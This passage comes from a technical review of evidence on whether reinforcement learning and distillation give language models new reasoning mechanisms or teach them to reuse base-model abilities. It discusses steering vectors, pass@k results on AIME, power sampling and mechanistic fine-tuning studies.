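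The conclusion about distillation also changed. In the preprint, where four of the five pairs involved distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that distillation, like reinforcement learning, may mainly teach a model when to use existing strategies. In the 2026 version, they say that distillation installs new mechanisms. An earlier conference abstract for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* lists five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones, while the final version has four of each and one mixed model. Adding QwQ-32B to the reinforcement-learning group would lower that group's average from 76% to about 65%, which would weaken the contrast with the distilled models but not remove it.

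For the Llama pair, the earlier vectors raised GSM8K accuracy from 37.8% to 54.6%, so some form of steering can help this base model. The later version recovered none of the gain, but that may be because training found weak vectors rather than because the base model lacked the necessary mechanisms.

Venhoff and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence, which they describe as independent. During training, the vectors for the reinforcement-learning models reached a much lower loss than those for the distilled models, so the steered base model predicted the fine-tuned model's tokens better. But a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so its text should stay close to what the base model would write. A distilled model learns to write like DeepSeek-R1, and the base model would predict that text less well even if both models calculated in exactly the same way.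 The improvement in loss from steering would be more informative than the final loss.

The broader claim that imitation changes more than reinforcement learning has good support. Meng and colleagues found that imitation training shifted the next-token probabilities at far more positions than reinforcement learning did, throughout the reply. Shi and colleagues' crosscoders also found more features that were nearly exclusive to the imitation-trained model. A method that steers sparsely with a handful of vectors will do worse when the change is spread over most of the text. But a widespread change could be new vocabulary and style as easily as new mechanisms. Ward and colleagues showed that at least one behaviour in the distilled Llama model, backtracking, partly reuses a direction from its base model.

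### Whether reinforcement learning widens what a model can solve

If reinforcement learning only teaches a model when to use what it has, the base model should be able to solve the same problems eventually, given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k at large values of k. They sample n solutions to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random set of k contains at least one:

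```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but that the base models catch up and often overtake them when given many. They concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently. They also found that distillation, in contrast, could extend the range of problems a model solved. This is probably the best outside support for Venhoff and colleagues' view of distillation.

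Du and colleagues' 29 problems fit this account, since the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The account is also to be expected because a problem that the model never solves during training gives it no successful solution to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can get past this limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats the question as unsettled and warns that contaminated benchmarks make it harder to answer.

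In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected to pass@k because it counts a right answer even if the working is wrong. They used a language model to check the working, and counted a solution only if both the answer and the working were correct. On AIME problems, the trained model then kept its lead over the base model at large k.

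The objection is serious for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on about 23% of problems, and models guess better than that. The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it depends on the judge. A judge that prefers the orderly style of trained models would widen their lead.

Zhang and colleagues provided newer figures in October 2026, from up to 512 attempts per problem. They checked only the final answers.

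| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base with the trained model's tokens at disagreements | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the trained model no longer leads the base model, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combination of the two models scores 6.1 points higher than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It also scores 5.9 points higher than the base model, though that interval just includes zero. The trained model's choices seem to be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, perhaps because training also made its solutions less varied. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the training created new lines of reasoning, since the combination runs both models at every token.

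They also tested whether the gain comes only from making likely solutions likelier. They used power sampling, which picks solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, this recovered 18–27% of the gain in three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement, although the sampler often failed to reach an answer within the length limit. Even if the base model can already produce the right solutions, training must do more than make its likely solutions likelier.

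### Earlier evidence for reuse

Two older studies looked inside models for the reuse that pass@k can only suggest. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues studied how Llama-7B and fine-tuned versions of it, including one trained on arithmetic, keep track of which object is in which box. All of them used the same circuit. Using cross-model activation patching, the researchers traced the fine-tuned models' improvement to parts of that circuit that had become better at handling information about an object's position. This is much closer to circuit evidence than a recovered benchmark score, but the task involves neither arithmetic nor written steps, and the base model could already do it fairly well.

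In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied fine-tuning in small models on artificial tasks. They knew which abilities the models had before fine-tuning, which nobody knows for a large language model. Fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added what they call a wrapper, a small change that controls how the model uses the ability. When an ability seemed lost after fine-tuning, removing a few components or retraining briefly could bring it back.

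A wrapper might select the right operation in the pencil problem, start a written solution or put the answer in a box. Only the first is plausibly part of a chain-of-thought circuit, but any of the three could produce a high gap recovered.
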